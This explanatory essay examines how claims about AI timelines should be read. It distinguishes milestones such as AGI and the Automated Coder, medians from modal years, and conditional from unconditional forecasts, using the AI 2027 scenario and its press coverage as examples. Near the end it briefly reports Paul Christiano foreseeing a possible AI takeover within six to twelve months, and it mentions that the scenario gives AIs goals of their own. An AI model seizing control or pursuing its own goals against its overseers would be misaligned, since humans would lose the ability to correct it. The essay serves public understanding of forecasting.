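# Point predictions, conditional forecasts and probabilities in claims about AI timelines

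## What kinds of claim are made about when transformative AI will arrive?

A timeline claim is a public statement about when AI will, may or would reach a stated level of capability. Company heads, academics, forecasting groups and government offices all make such claims, and their dates range from "already" to the next century. The dates vary partly because people disagree about the technology and partly because they are making different kinds of claim. Some name a year without qualification, some give a probability, and others describe what would happen if nobody slowed development down, but may not state that condition. Listeners who mistake one kind for another dispute things nobody asserted, or judge that a forecast has failed when nothing has yet tested it.

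### The milestones

*Transformative AI* is AI that changes society about as much as the industrial revolution did. The term goes back to Holden Karnofsky, writing for the funder Open Philanthropy in 2016. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) note that forecasters often define it numerically, for example as a tenfold acceleration in economic growth. Because the definition is based on AI's effects on society, a system that never leaves the laboratory does not meet it, however capable it is.

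*Artificial general intelligence* (AGI) is defined by ability. It roughly means AI that can do almost everything, but more precise definitions differ. Sarma and colleagues mean systems that can perform most economically valuable work at or above human level. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), a Forecasting Research Institute survey of AI experts and people with strong forecasting records, uses a much stricter definition. A commercially available system must outperform the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks, at no more than five times the cost of human labour.

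The AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario AI 2027, has more or less given up on the word. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, its forecasters use a ladder of narrower milestones:

- An *Automated Coder* can do all of an AI company's coding. In the plainer wording of the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering.
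- A *Superhuman AI Researcher* can also choose research directions and experiments as well as the company's best researcher, which makes its human researchers obsolete.
- A *Top-Expert-Dominating AI* (TED-AI) equals or beats the leading human experts in nearly every kind of cognitive work. With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could fully automate 95% of present-day remote jobs in the United States.
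- *Superintelligence* is much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks. The group's yardstick is that the gap between the AI and the best humans is twice the gap between the best humans and the median professional.

Forecast dates can depend heavily on the milestone chosen. In a 2023 survey, AI researchers gave a median of 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. To explain the gap, Sarma and colleagues suggest that full automation requires economic deployment as well as capability, and that answers vary with the wording of the question. Wording probably explains more of the 69 years. According to the AI Futures Project, the later date is for all occupations becoming fully *automatable*, and machines that outperform humans at every task should be able to do every job.

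Definitions matter even more to people who expect powerful AI soon. Ajeya Cotra, whose 2020 timelines model was influential, argues on the blog Planned Obsolescence that if someone expects it within a few years, changing the definition can easily double or triple their median forecast. Cotra divides the automation of AI research into three stages. At *adequacy*, AI systems could make at least some progress without any humans; at *parity*, losing the AI would slow research more than losing the humans; and at *supremacy*, removing the humans would speed research up. Cotra expects adequacy within a couple of years, parity perhaps a couple of years later and supremacy within another year. Two people who agree about how the technology will develop could therefore give dates three years apart for "automated AI research" because they mean different stages.

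The predicted date also depends on where the milestone has to happen. Sarma and colleagues separate the first existence of a capability, probably inside the company that built it, from its deployment in widely used products and from the start of measurable effects on society. In American manufacturing, productivity gains from electricity came two to four decades after its first adoption, though software spreads much faster than electric motors did. So a computer scientist who predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist who predicts no major effect on labour until 2045 may both be right.

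A claim with no defined milestone cannot be checked. When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in September 2026, the company's president, Greg Brockman, told reporters it was "not unreasonable to feel that we are now in the AGI era". In the same briefing, he described AGI as a "gray, fuzzy thing" and a "mission concept or spiritual concept" (Siegler, *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour*, 2026). Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. The AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man specified a definition, a test or a threshold.

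A critic cannot simply supply the missing definition, because different definitions lead to different verdicts. Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, tested a strong claim that AGI had arrived against several families of definition, using evidence from 2024 and 2025. The claim could be upheld under definitions that measure task performance, but not under those based on a human-like profile of mental abilities or on how efficiently a system learns new skills. Economic definitions gave no answer without data on AI replacing workers. The same dispute followed a 2026 comment in *Nature* in which four academics argued that AGI was already here, as Johnson reports for the University of California. Marcus (2026) replied in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated* that their argument depended on redefining the term. "AGI by 2029" has the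 same problem if the speaker attaches no test, because some people will say it has already come true while others could still be saying in 2035 that it was wrong.

A precisely defined milestone can still be hard to check. For example, a company is unlikely to dismiss its engineers to find out whether it has an Automated Coder. The Forecasting Research Institute avoids this problem by asking when more than half of its own panel will agree that AGI, as defined, exists. That makes the question answerable, but forecasters are then predicting the panel's opinion.

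### Credences and distributions

A *credence* is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0% to 100%. Someone unsure when a milestone will arrive has a credence for each possible date and one for "never", which together form a *probability distribution*. A distribution is awkward to quote, so people quote one number from it. The *median date* is the date by which the forecaster thinks the event is 50% likely to have happened. The *modal year* is the year with the highest probability. The *mean* is the average of all the dates, each weighted by its probability.

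The mode, median and mean of a forecast can lie far apart. In December 2025 Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project gave a 10% chance of an Automated Coder by the middle of 2027, 50% by the middle of 2032 and 90% by 2085. (By April 2026 his median had moved earlier by more than a year.) The first two dates are five years apart, and the last two more than fifty. In a distribution this skewed, the modal year usually falls before the median, and the mean falls after it because a small chance of a very late date raises the average. If the forecaster gives any probability to "never", the mean has no finite value. The median is still finite as long as "never" gets less than half, but it may be of little use. One of the models in an older review by the research group Epoch AI gave a 20% chance of transformative AI by 2100, which shows only that its median was later than 2100.

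The most likely of several outcomes can still have a probability below 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute asked its panel how large AI's effect on society would be by 2040, on a scale that ranks technologies by their impact. Experts gave the most probability, 35% on average, to "technology of the century", the level of electricity. That left 65% for the other outcomes combined.

### Conditions

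The probability that something happens, with everything the forecaster expects already counted in, is written P(A). Here A might be "AGI arrives by the end of 2029". The probability that A happens supposing that something else, B, is true is the *conditional probability* of A given B, written P(A given B) or P(A | B). Picture all the futures the forecaster thinks possible, weighted by probability, and throw away every one in which B is false. P(A | B) is the share of what remains in which A happens:

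P(A | B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The formula gives no clue to how likely B is. To get back to P(A), a forecaster needs that figure, and a view of what happens if B fails:

P(A) = P(A | B) × P(B) + P(A | not B) × P(not B)

Suppose a forecaster gives AGI by 2029 a 60% chance if no government slows development and a 10% chance if one does, and thinks a slowdown is 40% likely. The overall probability of AGI by 2029 is then 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.40. The forecaster could honestly report either the conditional 60% or the overall 40%, and a listener who heard only one figure could easily mistake it for the forecaster's whole view.

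The median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel gave an 80% chance that a majority of the panel would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the experts' median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and a 75% chance by 2065. Summarizing this as "experts say 2050" omits the condition. Multiplying by the 80% gives about a 40% chance by 2050, and the chance reaches 50% around 2057. These results are rough because the 80% and the 2050 are medians across many experts, and no single expert need have given both.

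### Form and scope

Claims about timelines differ in both *form* and *scope*. The labels "prediction", "conditional forecast" and "credence" mix these two properties, so more than one label can apply to the same claim. The panel's 2050 figure, for example, is both a probability and conditional. A claim's form is either a single date or a probability, and a single date given without a probability is a *point prediction*. In scope, an *unconditional forecast* is about the actual world and takes likely policy responses into account, while a *conditional forecast* is about what happens if a stated condition holds. Some claims also rest on a *tacit condition*, which the forecaster assumes but does not state.

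| Scope | Form: a single date | Form: a probability |
|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | "AGI will arrive by 2029." | "There is a 40% chance of AGI by 2029." |
| Stated condition | "If no government slows development, AGI will arrive by 2029." | "If no government slows development, there is a 60% chance of AGI by 2029." |
| Tacit condition (no slowdown) | "AGI will arrive by 2029." | "There is a 60% chance of AGI by 2029." |

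The top and bottom rows have the same wording apart from the number, so a reader can't tell from the sentence which row it belongs to, and sometimes the speaker doesn't know either. AI 2027's *Timelines Forecast* (2025) listed "no government or self-imposed slowdown" among its assumptions. But in a 2026 update, the AI Futures Project admitted it had not been very clear whether its forecasts were about the actual world or one in which AI advances as fast as is technically feasible. It said some of its forecasters had assumed the fastest feasible pace, while its supplementary materials implied the actual world. It has now openly adopted the "technically feasible" condition.

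### Warnings, scenarios and recommendations

A *warning* is a claim about what will happen unless someone acts, made to prompt that action. It contains a conditional forecast, but the person giving it hopes the condition won't be met. Without the "unless", it becomes a plain prediction. A *scenario* is a story about one possible future. People who write scenarios for planning want to know how a policy would fare in that future, and they need not think it likely. A *recommendation* is a claim about what somebody ought to do.

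The UK Government Office for Science's *AI Scenarios 2030*, published in June 2026, is a clear example of scenarios written for planning. Its five scenarios range from "Slow Burn", in which AI progress slows, to "Take-Off", in which AI outperforms experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by 2030. The office describes them as "not predictions" and declines to estimate how likely each one is, so it would be wrong to report that the British government expects Take-Off by 2030. The real future may also mix elements of several scenarios, so a total probability of 100% could not be divided among the five. The scenarios leave out any intervention by the UK government so that departments can add their own policies and see what changes.

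The label applies to the scenarios, though, not to every sentence around them. The office's key findings include a vague forecast that AI systems will "likely operate even more autonomously" by 2030. Another key finding is a warning that AI could cause serious, potentially even existential harms "without government intervention". The word "could" makes this warning nearly impossible to refute.

One example of a recommendation is a 2026 statement that Clark describes in the newsletter Import AI. In it, some 1,337 employees of AI companies asked the US government to support an international effort to build tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". The request gives no date or probability, and people with quite different timelines could sign it, though a reader may guess that many signatories consider fast progress a real possibility.

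### One sentence, four readings

The claim "AGI will arrive by 2029" has at least four readings, even if we use the Forecasting Research Institute's definition of AGI and set the deadline at the last day of 2029.

1. *It will happen, whatever anyone does or is likely to do.* This is an unconditional point prediction. If 2030 begins without AGI, it was wrong.
2. *I think it is 70% likely to happen.* This is an unconditional credence. No single outcome can refute it, because the speaker also allowed a 30% chance of the opposite. What would count against the speaker is a long run of claims made at 70% of which far fewer than 70% came true. The speaker could also be inconsistent, for instance by giving 80% to AGI by 2028.
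3. *It will happen if no government slows development.* This is a conditional point prediction. It is wrong only if governments leave development alone and AGI still fails to arrive. If a government does impose a slowdown and 2030 begins without AGI, the claim has been neither confirmed nor refuted.
4. *If no government slows development, I think it is 70% likely to happen.* This is a conditional credence, and the hardest of the four to test. It takes a run of such claims, and only those whose conditions came true can go into the count.

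If AGI does not exist on 1 January 2030, a critic can immediately conclude that the speaker was wrong only on the first reading. On the third reading, the critic must first show that no slowdown took place.

Four questions are enough to sort most timeline claims:

- Which milestone does the speaker mean, by what test, and does it have to exist, be in wide use or change society?
- What probability does the speaker give it, and if there is only a date, is that date a median, a mode, a mean or a flat prediction?
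- Which condition does the claim depend on, stated or tacit?
- How likely does the speaker think that condition is?

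## What does a single date in a timeline claim stand for?

A forecaster who answers "when?" with a year has usually picked one point out of a distribution, and not everyone picks the same point. Suppose that at the end of 2026 someone holds these credences about when AGI will arrive:

| AGI arrives in | Probability | Chance that AGI exists by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 15% | 15% |
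| 2028 | 13% | 28% |
| 2029 | 11% | 39% |
| 2030 | 9% | 48% |
| 2031 | 8% | 56% |
| Some later year | 34%, spread thinly | rises slowly to 90% |
| Never | 10% | |

The most likely year (the mode) is 2027. The running total reaches 48% at the end of 2030, so the median falls early in 2031. There is no finite mean, because the forecaster puts 10% on "never". The forecaster could average only the futures in which AGI arrives, but that mean depends on a guess about the distant years. It is about 2037 if the late arrivals come in 2050 on average, and about 2044 if they come in 2070. A forecaster with these beliefs could therefore honestly give 2027, 2031, 2037 or 2044 as the date.

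A forecaster is *well calibrated* if things they give a 15% chance happen about 15% of the time. Even a well-calibrated forecaster with these credences who names the most likely year will be wrong about 85% of the time. Naming the median year, 2031, would be wrong even more often, because the chance that AGI arrives in that year is only 8%.

The dates can also move without the forecaster changing their mind. Suppose 2027 passes without AGI and the forecaster learns nothing else. The 15% on 2027 drops out, and each remaining probability is divided by 0.85 so that the total is again 100%. The modal year becomes 2028, again with about 15%, and the median moves to 2032 or soon after. A newspaper could mistake this for a change of view and report that the forecaster had "delayed" AGI by a year.

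The long tail exists because AGI can't arrive before today but could be delayed for many reasons. Scott Alexander, the blogger who helped write AI 2027, lists several in *My AI Opinions*: progress might stall, computing power might run short around 2028, or existing AI might be unsuited to most jobs in some way that its other limitations now hide. For dates past 2045, he relies partly on a residual worry that "maybe I'm fundamentally wrong about everything".

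### AI 2027 and its modal year

Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who leads the AI Futures Project, set his median for AGI at 2027 in late 2022. It was still 2027 in January 2024, when the group began drafting the scenario that became AI 2027. In February 2025 he moved it to 2028, mainly because of an argument that Lifland and another forecaster, Nikola Jurkovic, were developing about the gaps between doing well on benchmarks and doing real engineering work.

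By then the story was nearly finished. Lifland said in episode 50 of the podcast AXRP (2026) that moving it to 2028 or 2029 would have been "a pretty large amount of work". Kokotajlo gave the same reason in the comments under *Analyzing a critique of the AI 2027 timeline forecasts*, and added that a later date would not really have changed the implications. The team kept 2027, which was still Kokotajlo's modal year. Lifland said it was also at or near everyone else's.

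Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues published *AI 2027* on 3 April 2025, when Kokotajlo's median was 2028 and Lifland's was 2031. *AI 2027* says in its first footnote that its authors' medians were "somewhat longer" than the scenario, which showed "something like our mode". In his launch post, *Introducing AI 2027*, subtitled "Or maybe 2028, it's complicated", Alexander gave Kokotajlo's median and suggested thinking of the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario", which presumably means that about four futures in five would be slower.

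A detailed story can't just follow the most likely outcome at every step. Lifland's example is some very strange event with a 3% chance each month. A writer who always picks the most likely outcome will leave it out of every month, yet the chance of at least one such event over two years is about 52%. So the team included specifics that it thought unlikely. Lifland recalls giving perhaps a 10% or 20% chance to the particular goals that the AIs have in the scenario. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University, objected at the time that the future would almost certainly not go exactly as described. The team agreed, but this is true of any detailed scenario and doesn't show how likely AGI was in 2027.

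In November 2025 Kokotajlo wrote on X that things were going somewhat slower than in the scenario, and that his answer was now "around 2030, lots of uncertainty though". Marcus responded with *The AI 2027 doomsday scenario has officially been postponed*. According to Marcus, Sriram Krishnan, then the White House's senior policy adviser on AI, was angry and felt that the authors had sold him "a bill of goods". Marcus complained that national policy and much investment were now based on a fantasy.

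The critics had a point, because many people see only a title, and this title was a date. The front page described the scenario as the authors' "best guess" and their goal as "predictive accuracy". The footnote did not give the medians. The timelines supplement gave Lifland's and Jurkovic's, because they had written it, but, as far as Kokotajlo could remember, not his own. Readers had to find the lead author's median in Alexander's blog post, in Kokotajlo's posts or in an interview. But "postponed" was the wrong word, because the authors had never been confident of 2027 and Kokotajlo's median was already later than that when they published. On 22 November they added a note to the front page to explain that 2027 had been their modal year and their medians were later.

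### The January 2026 correction

The note did not prevent a second round of confusion. The group released the AI Futures Model on 31 December 2025, and a week later The Guardian published *Leading AI Expert Delays Timeline for Its Possible Destruction of Humanity* (2026), which also ran in the Irish Examiner. The article compared the old date for autonomous coding, 2027, with a new one, the "early 2030s", and gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* made a similar comparison. The Guardian and The Independent both correctly reported that 2027 had been the "most likely" year, but then compared it with a figure of a different kind.

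On 27 January 2026 the AI Futures Project published a correction, *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. It objected that some papers had implied confidence in 2027 and that several had compared an old mode with a new median, or with the new model's output at median parameters. The like-for-like figures for AGI (in the sense of Top-Expert-Dominating AI) were these:

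| Forecaster | Modal year, April 2025 | Median, April 2025 | Median, January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | 2027 | 2028 | December 2030 |
| Lifland | 2027 or close to it | 2031 | January 2035 |

Kokotajlo's median had moved later by about two and a half years and Lifland's by about three and a half, so the newspapers had the direction right. But a reader who subtracted the old date for superintelligence from the new one would get seven years. The Independent also mentioned "about a three-year delay", which is close to the real change but inconsistent with the two dates it gave.

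Running a model with every parameter at its median can give a different date from the model's median forecast. Suppose a project has two consecutive steps, each with a 60% chance of taking one year and a 40% chance of taking ten. The median for each step is one year, so a run at median parameters gives two years. But there is only a 36% chance that both steps take one year, so the median for the whole project is eleven years. The AI Futures Model has many more uncertain inputs, and the group warns that its two figures sometimes differ significantly.

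The model's website also used Lifland's parameters by default, so some of the papers credited Kokotajlo with dates that came from Lifland's numbers. Lifland's own forecast differed from those dates. He put the Automated Coder about a year and a half later than the model did, but he put Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier because he thought the model was too slow toward the end. In the *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), the group's third forecaster, Brendan Halstead, lowered his model result of a 70% chance of an Automated Coder by January 2030 to 60% because he thought it was too confident.

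The group called the comparison of modes with medians an understandable mistake and accepted part of the blame, admitting that it had not given its new mode or its old medians much prominence. In the comments on a forum copy of *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed*, one author said they had written to each publication's contact address. Only one publication replied, and it denied that anything was wrong with its article.

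The delay did not last. In April 2026 the AI Futures Project moved its medians for Top-Expert-Dominating AI about a year and a half earlier. In August it moved them slightly earlier again, by then explicitly assuming that nobody slows development down. In late November the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel recorded a conversation between Kokotajlo and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of Epoch AI. According to *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo gave more than a 50% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029 that produces AIs more competent than any human expert. That puts his median at 2028 or earlier, roughly where it was when AI 2027 came out.

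Patel also wrote that Kokotajlo "of course, expects superintelligence next year". If "expects" means that 2027 is the most likely year, the claim repeats the earlier mode. If it means "more likely than not", the claim is much stronger than the one about 2029. Patel's summary doesn't make clear which he meant.

### How company leaders word their dates

The heads of AI companies seldom publish distributions, so readers have to infer probabilities from hedges such as "most likely". In January 2025, Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, said that AI "smarter than almost all humans at almost all things" was "most likely to happen in 2026-2027" (quoted in Toby Ord's essay *Broad Timelines*, published by Forethought). This may mean that the chance of it happening in those two years is above 50%, or only that no other pair of years is more likely. In the invented distribution above, the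 most likely pair of years is 2027 and 2028, with a combined probability of 28%.

A month later Amodei's wording was "Possibly by 2026 or 2027 (and almost certainly no later than 2030)". "Possibly" commits him to very little, and could fairly describe a 20% chance. His real forecast is in the brackets. "Almost certainly" leaves perhaps 5% for any later date, so if 2031 begins without what Amodei calls a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", he will have been badly wrong. But people tend to repeat the early date. In January 2026 a small newsletter, *AGI Forecasting*, reported that Amodei had repeated his forecast of "Nobel laureate-level" AI by 2026–2027, but did not mention an outer limit.

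A date can also stand for a goal. In October 2025, Sam Altman of OpenAI said that the company had an "internal goal" of building an automated AI researcher, a narrower milestone than AGI, by March 2028. He added, "We may totally fail at this goal." A company can sensibly set a goal that it has only, say, a 30% chance of meeting, so we can't infer from the date how likely Altman thinks success is.

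AI 2027 itself left out some hedges of this sort. According to its introduction, the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic "predicted" that AGI would come within five years. But the Wall Street Journal item it links to for Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, has "could" in its headline. For Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, AI 2027 gives neither his words nor a probability, so a reader can't tell whether five years was his median or his outer limit.

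A commenter on *The case for AGI by 2030* recalls that nearly every year from 2015 to 2025, Elon Musk said fully self-driving cars were a year away or would come by the end of the year. The commenter suspects technology executives of doing the same with AI, always putting the breakthrough the same distance away. How much this record counts against Musk depends on what he meant by "next year". Suppose he missed ten times in a row. If he gave each date a 15% chance, that would happen about one time in five. If he gave each a 50% chance, it would happen about once in a thousand. A run of misses is therefore much stronger evidence against dates meant as confident predictions than against dates meant only as the single most likely year.

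More early dates appeared in November 2026. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, describes how a report from the evaluation group METR led many people to reconsider. The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano now saw a potential takeover by AIs within six to twelve months, and Patel expected superintelligence by 2030. The next day the news site Defense One ran Croxton (2026), *'I was seriously wrong'*, whose full headline reports experts as saying that superintelligent AI "may arrive as soon as next year". "As soon as" gives the early edge of a distribution but not its centre. The invented forecaster above could say that AGI may arrive as soon as 2027 whether they gave that year a probability of 15% or 2%.

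### Sceptics' dates

Sceptics make flat predictions too. In the article on the "postponed" scenario, Marcus wrote that AGI "is NOT in fact coming in Trump's second term, and never was". This prediction has a deadline, January 2029, and no hedge, but it lacks a test for AGI. Marcus also claimed Kokotajlo as an ally, since both now thought AGI would probably not come this decade. This was partly fair, because with a median around 2030, Kokotajlo's probability of AGI by the end of 2029 would have been a little under half. But Ord calculates that a distribution Kokotajlo published in 2026 gave a 28% chance of AI as good as top human experts during the current presidential term. Someone could describe that chance as "probably not" and still spend a great deal of money preparing for it, which would make no sense if they were certain AGI was not coming.

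Erdil is a sceptic who gives probabilities. Ord cites his median for the full automation of remote work as 2045, and Patel reports that by November 2026 his median for full automation was 2040. Yet Erdil also gave about a 20% chance to an intelligence explosion before 2029, while Kokotajlo gave it more than 50%. The two agreed that the gap between their probabilities was not huge, and that either figure was high enough to require a serious plan. Patel had expected a debate, but they agreed on far more than he had thought they would. Someone who heard only Erdil's "2040" and Kokotajlo's "next year" would think their views were very far apart.

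### Ord's case for a wide range

Ord concludes from disagreements like this that people should have *broad* timelines rather than short or long ones. Well-informed people disagree by decades, and anyone with a narrow forecast must think that almost none of the others could be seeing more clearly. He also notes that the experts with famous dates have broad distributions. Kokotajlo's peaked in 2028, with only a 27% chance of arrival by then. Its median was 2030, and its middle 80% ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. Ord's own median for transformative AI is 2038, and his 80% range runs from 3 to 100 years away.

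The choice of time unit can change which outcome is most likely. In Kokotajlo's distribution, the most likely year was 2028, which falls in the current presidential term. But the most likely term was the next one, at 35%, compared with 28% for the current term and 37% for all later terms combined.

Ord also has a practical worry about single dates: he thinks most people take a named year as the point when they can start complaining that nothing has happened, even if academics hope they will take it as a median. "Four years" sounds like "between three and five". Because so many media outlets reported AI 2027 as a sharp prediction, he expects some people to treat the end of 2027 as a refutation of everyone who worries about AI.

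Single dates are also bad for planning. Ord estimates that a book needs about five years to have an effect, and that transformative AI has about a 20% chance of arriving in that time. The risk of coming out too late therefore reduces a book's expected value by only about a fifth. A writer who planned around 2028 alone would never start the book, while one who planned around 2038 alone would ignore the risk. A wide range also doesn't entitle a government to pick the date it likes best. Ord compares this to a mayor ignoring a 20% chance that the local volcano will erupt next year.

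His argument from disagreement is weaker than it looks because he pools forecasts of different things: the replacement of 99% of remote jobs, AI that matches top experts, and machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people. He warns about this himself. Some of the spread therefore comes from definitions, and a forecaster who has fixed on one milestone need not widen the range to cover the others. The argument also depends on the other experts being about as well placed to judge, which someone with inside knowledge of a laboratory's results might reasonably deny. But Kokotajlo, who has worked at such a laboratory, still gave a range of more than twenty years for a single milestone.

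A range also loses information. Two people could both say "2027 to after 2050" even if one gives AGI a 48% chance of arriving by the end of 2030 and the other gives it 15%. Stating the dates by which they think AGI has a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of arriving, and the probability that it never does, would show this difference and take only one more line.

### Is one exact distribution already too precise?

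Ord's advice still leaves each person with a single distribution, and some critics of AI forecasting think even that is too precise. Suppose a modeller has no good reason to prefer 40 or 50 as the value of some input. Choosing 45 adds precision that the evidence doesn't support. These critics would instead run the model on every value from 40 to 50 and report the spread. The result is a set of distributions and, for any given date, a range of probabilities, such as "35% to 65% by the end of 2030". Philosophers call this an *imprecise credence*. It differs from a broad distribution, which may cover a century but still gives an exact probability for every year. Someone with an imprecise credence can still rule out some distributions. They may have good grounds for rejecting a median of 2060 but none for choosing between 2032 and 2035.

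Published medians give critics of exact numbers some support. In January 2026 Kokotajlo's median, stated to the month, was December 2030, and by April it was about eighteen months earlier. Defenders can answer that a credence should change with new evidence, and that the median only ever gave the date by which he then thought the event as likely as not to have happened. That is a good answer, but readers couldn't tell from the median alone how easily it would change.

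Modellers also reply that stating exact inputs lets others examine their reasoning. Anyone who disagrees with a value in the AI Futures Model can enter another and see how the outputs change. The critics welcome this but want the outputs labelled as illustrations, because readers will otherwise assume they are what the modellers believe.

A more theoretical reply, which goes back to the philosopher Adam Elga, is about decisions. Suppose someone whose credence in AGI by the end of 2030 is "35% to 65%" is offered two bets. The first wins £12 if AGI arrives by then and loses £10 if it doesn't. The second wins £12 if it doesn't and loses £10 if it does. The first bet looks bad at 35% and the second looks bad at 65%, so on a common reading of imprecise credences the person may turn down both, even though together they win £2 whatever happens. Anyone with a single exact credence would accept at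 least one. The usual defence is that a sensible person would notice the pair and judge the two bets together, which works if both offers are known in advance.

A government department that will fund a programme only if AGI by 2030 is more likely than not can't decide from "35% to 65%" alone. It needs a further rule, such as preparing for the worst case in the range, which here means funding the programme, or taking the middle, which brings back the exact number that the critics wanted to avoid. The critics can fairly reply that the department now knows its decision rests on that rule and not on the evidence. A forecaster can give the department both an estimate and a range in one sentence: "About 50% by the end of 2030, though I couldn't argue with someone who said 35% or 65%."

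## What do AI timeline forecasts assume about policy?

Someone who gives AGI "about a 50% chance by the end of 2030" may or may not have accounted for the chance that governments or companies will slow AI development. Congress could cap the size of training runs, the United States and China could sign a treaty, or the leading companies could agree to hold back together. A forecaster who ignored these possibilities would probably give a lower figure after including them.

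### How beliefs about politics change the total

The formula for an overall probability works for any number of possible policies, including doing nothing, as long as exactly one of them will turn out to hold:

P(A) = P(A | policy 1) × P(policy 1) + P(A | policy 2) × P(policy 2) + …

Suppose two forecasters agree that AGI has a 70% chance of arriving by the end of 2028 if nobody slows development, and a 10% chance if somebody does. The first thinks a slowdown is 40% likely, which gives an overall probability of 0.7 × 0.6 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 0.46. The second thinks a slowdown is only 10% likely, and gets 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.64. The first will therefore say that AGI probably won't arrive by then, and the second will say that it probably will. Their disagreement is entirely about politics, so they wouldn't find it by debating chips and algorithms.

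Two forecasters can publish the same overall probability of AGI and have very different views of the technology. One might arrive at 50% by thinking that AGI is 50% likely and a slowdown impossible. Another might arrive at 50% by thinking that AGI is 80% likely without a slowdown and 10% likely with one, and that a slowdown has about a 43% chance. A forecast can also change when the forecaster's view of the technology hasn't. Someone who thinks AGI is 70% likely without a slowdown and 10% likely with one would publish 64% if they gave a slowdown a 10% chance. If the news then persuaded them that a slowdown was 40% likely, their published figure would fall to 46%.

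"A slowdown" can also mean very different policies. Suppose there is a 60% chance of no slowdown, in which case the probability of AGI by 2028 is 70%; a 25% chance of American licensing rules, which reduce it to 50%; and a 15% chance of an international deal, which reduces it to 5%. The overall probability is then about 55%. Given *some* slowdown, it is about 33%, a weighted average of the 50% and the 5%. Anyone who assumed some slowdown and then became convinced that licensing would pass and the deal would fail should raise the 33% to 50%.

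### The AI Futures Project changes its condition

In January 2026 the AI Futures Project called its medians "all-things-considered" forecasts, which it defined as forecasts of "what will happen in the world", adjusted for whatever its models had left out. Read literally, this included the chance of a slowdown, but not all of the group's forecasters had been allowing for one. In the August *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, the group made its forecasts conditional on AI advancing as fast as is technically feasible. It thought this was more informative than guessing the likelihood of various degrees of slowdown, and it edited its older supplementary material to match.

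On that basis, the three forecasters gave these dates for the Automated Coder, the AI that a company would keep in preference to all its human software engineers:

| Forecaster | 10% chance by | 50% chance by | 90% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kokotajlo | January 2027 | November 2027 | April 2030 |
| Halstead | January 2027 | January 2029 | January 2050 |
| Lifland | June 2027 | January 2030 | October 2070 |

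They gave only technical reasons for departing from their model's output. Lifland worried about shortages of training data and mistakes in the model. Halstead thought the difficulty of making AIs reliable and well aligned might become the bottleneck. As the condition requires, nobody moved a date because of an election or a treaty.

The condition has little effect on the dates in the first column, because a government would have to act very quickly to change them, but it makes the dates in the last column rather strange. Suppose there is a 5% chance each year that a serious slowdown begins. The chance of avoiding one is then 60% over ten years and about 10% over the 44 years to Lifland's last date, October 2070. That date is a sensible way to express that full coding automation might be extremely hard. It is a poor guide to what the world will be like in 2070, because companies probably won't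 push AI forward at full speed for two generations without anyone stopping them.

Changing the condition also makes old and new forecasts harder to compare. According to the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo's median for the Automated Coder was mid-2028 in April and November 2027 by August. Some of that shift of about seven months might come from no longer allowing for a slowdown, but the group didn't say which forecasters had been allowing for one, so outsiders can't tell how much. The effect is probably small, since the group said its timelines had got only slightly shorter.

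Policy assumptions are even less clear in the AI Futures Project's long-run record of AGI medians, which it assembled from old posts, forum comments and survey answers. Kokotajlo forecast a "point of no return" in 2020 and the automation of 99% of remote jobs in 2023. The record doesn't include what he assumed about governments in either forecast.

### "Assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown"

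On 5 November 2026 METR released its report on the pace of research at Anthropic. METR estimated that since October 2025 the company's models had been improving on a combined set of tests at 1.9 times their earlier rate, and guessed that AI might now account for about 80% of the extra speed. Since 80% of 0.9 is about 0.7, the AI Futures Project took the report to mean that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. In August, even Kokotajlo's model-based forecast had given less than a 4% chance of a speed-up that large by November.

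Five days later, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought a Superhuman AI Researcher would likely arrive in 2027, "assuming no substantial deliberate slowdown". Before the METR report, Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had given it a 50% chance of arriving before 2029.

This is a looser condition than the one from August. A war over Taiwan that stopped the supply of advanced chips, or a financial crash that stopped companies from building data centres, would keep AI from advancing as fast as is technically feasible, but neither would be a *deliberate* slowdown. If one of them happened in 2027 and the Superhuman AI Researcher did not appear, the forecasters would have an excuse under the August condition but not under the November one. "Substantial" is also undefined. It presumably covers a two-year treaty but not a three-month pause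 at one company, and the cases in between are unclear.

The methods behind the forecast also assume that the companies keep racing, because the data come from a period when they were racing. Lifland and colleagues extended several recent trends to see when they would reach the milestone. A straight line through AI's improving *research taste*, its skill at choosing which experiments to run, gave July or September 2027. Anthropic's figures for how much of its research AI now does gave late 2027, and employees' own estimates of how much faster AI makes them gave mid-2028. One of the methods also has a technical condition. A simple model by the researcher Tom Davidson gives superintelligence in about a year *if* AI can keep speeding up its own progress through better software, without more chips.

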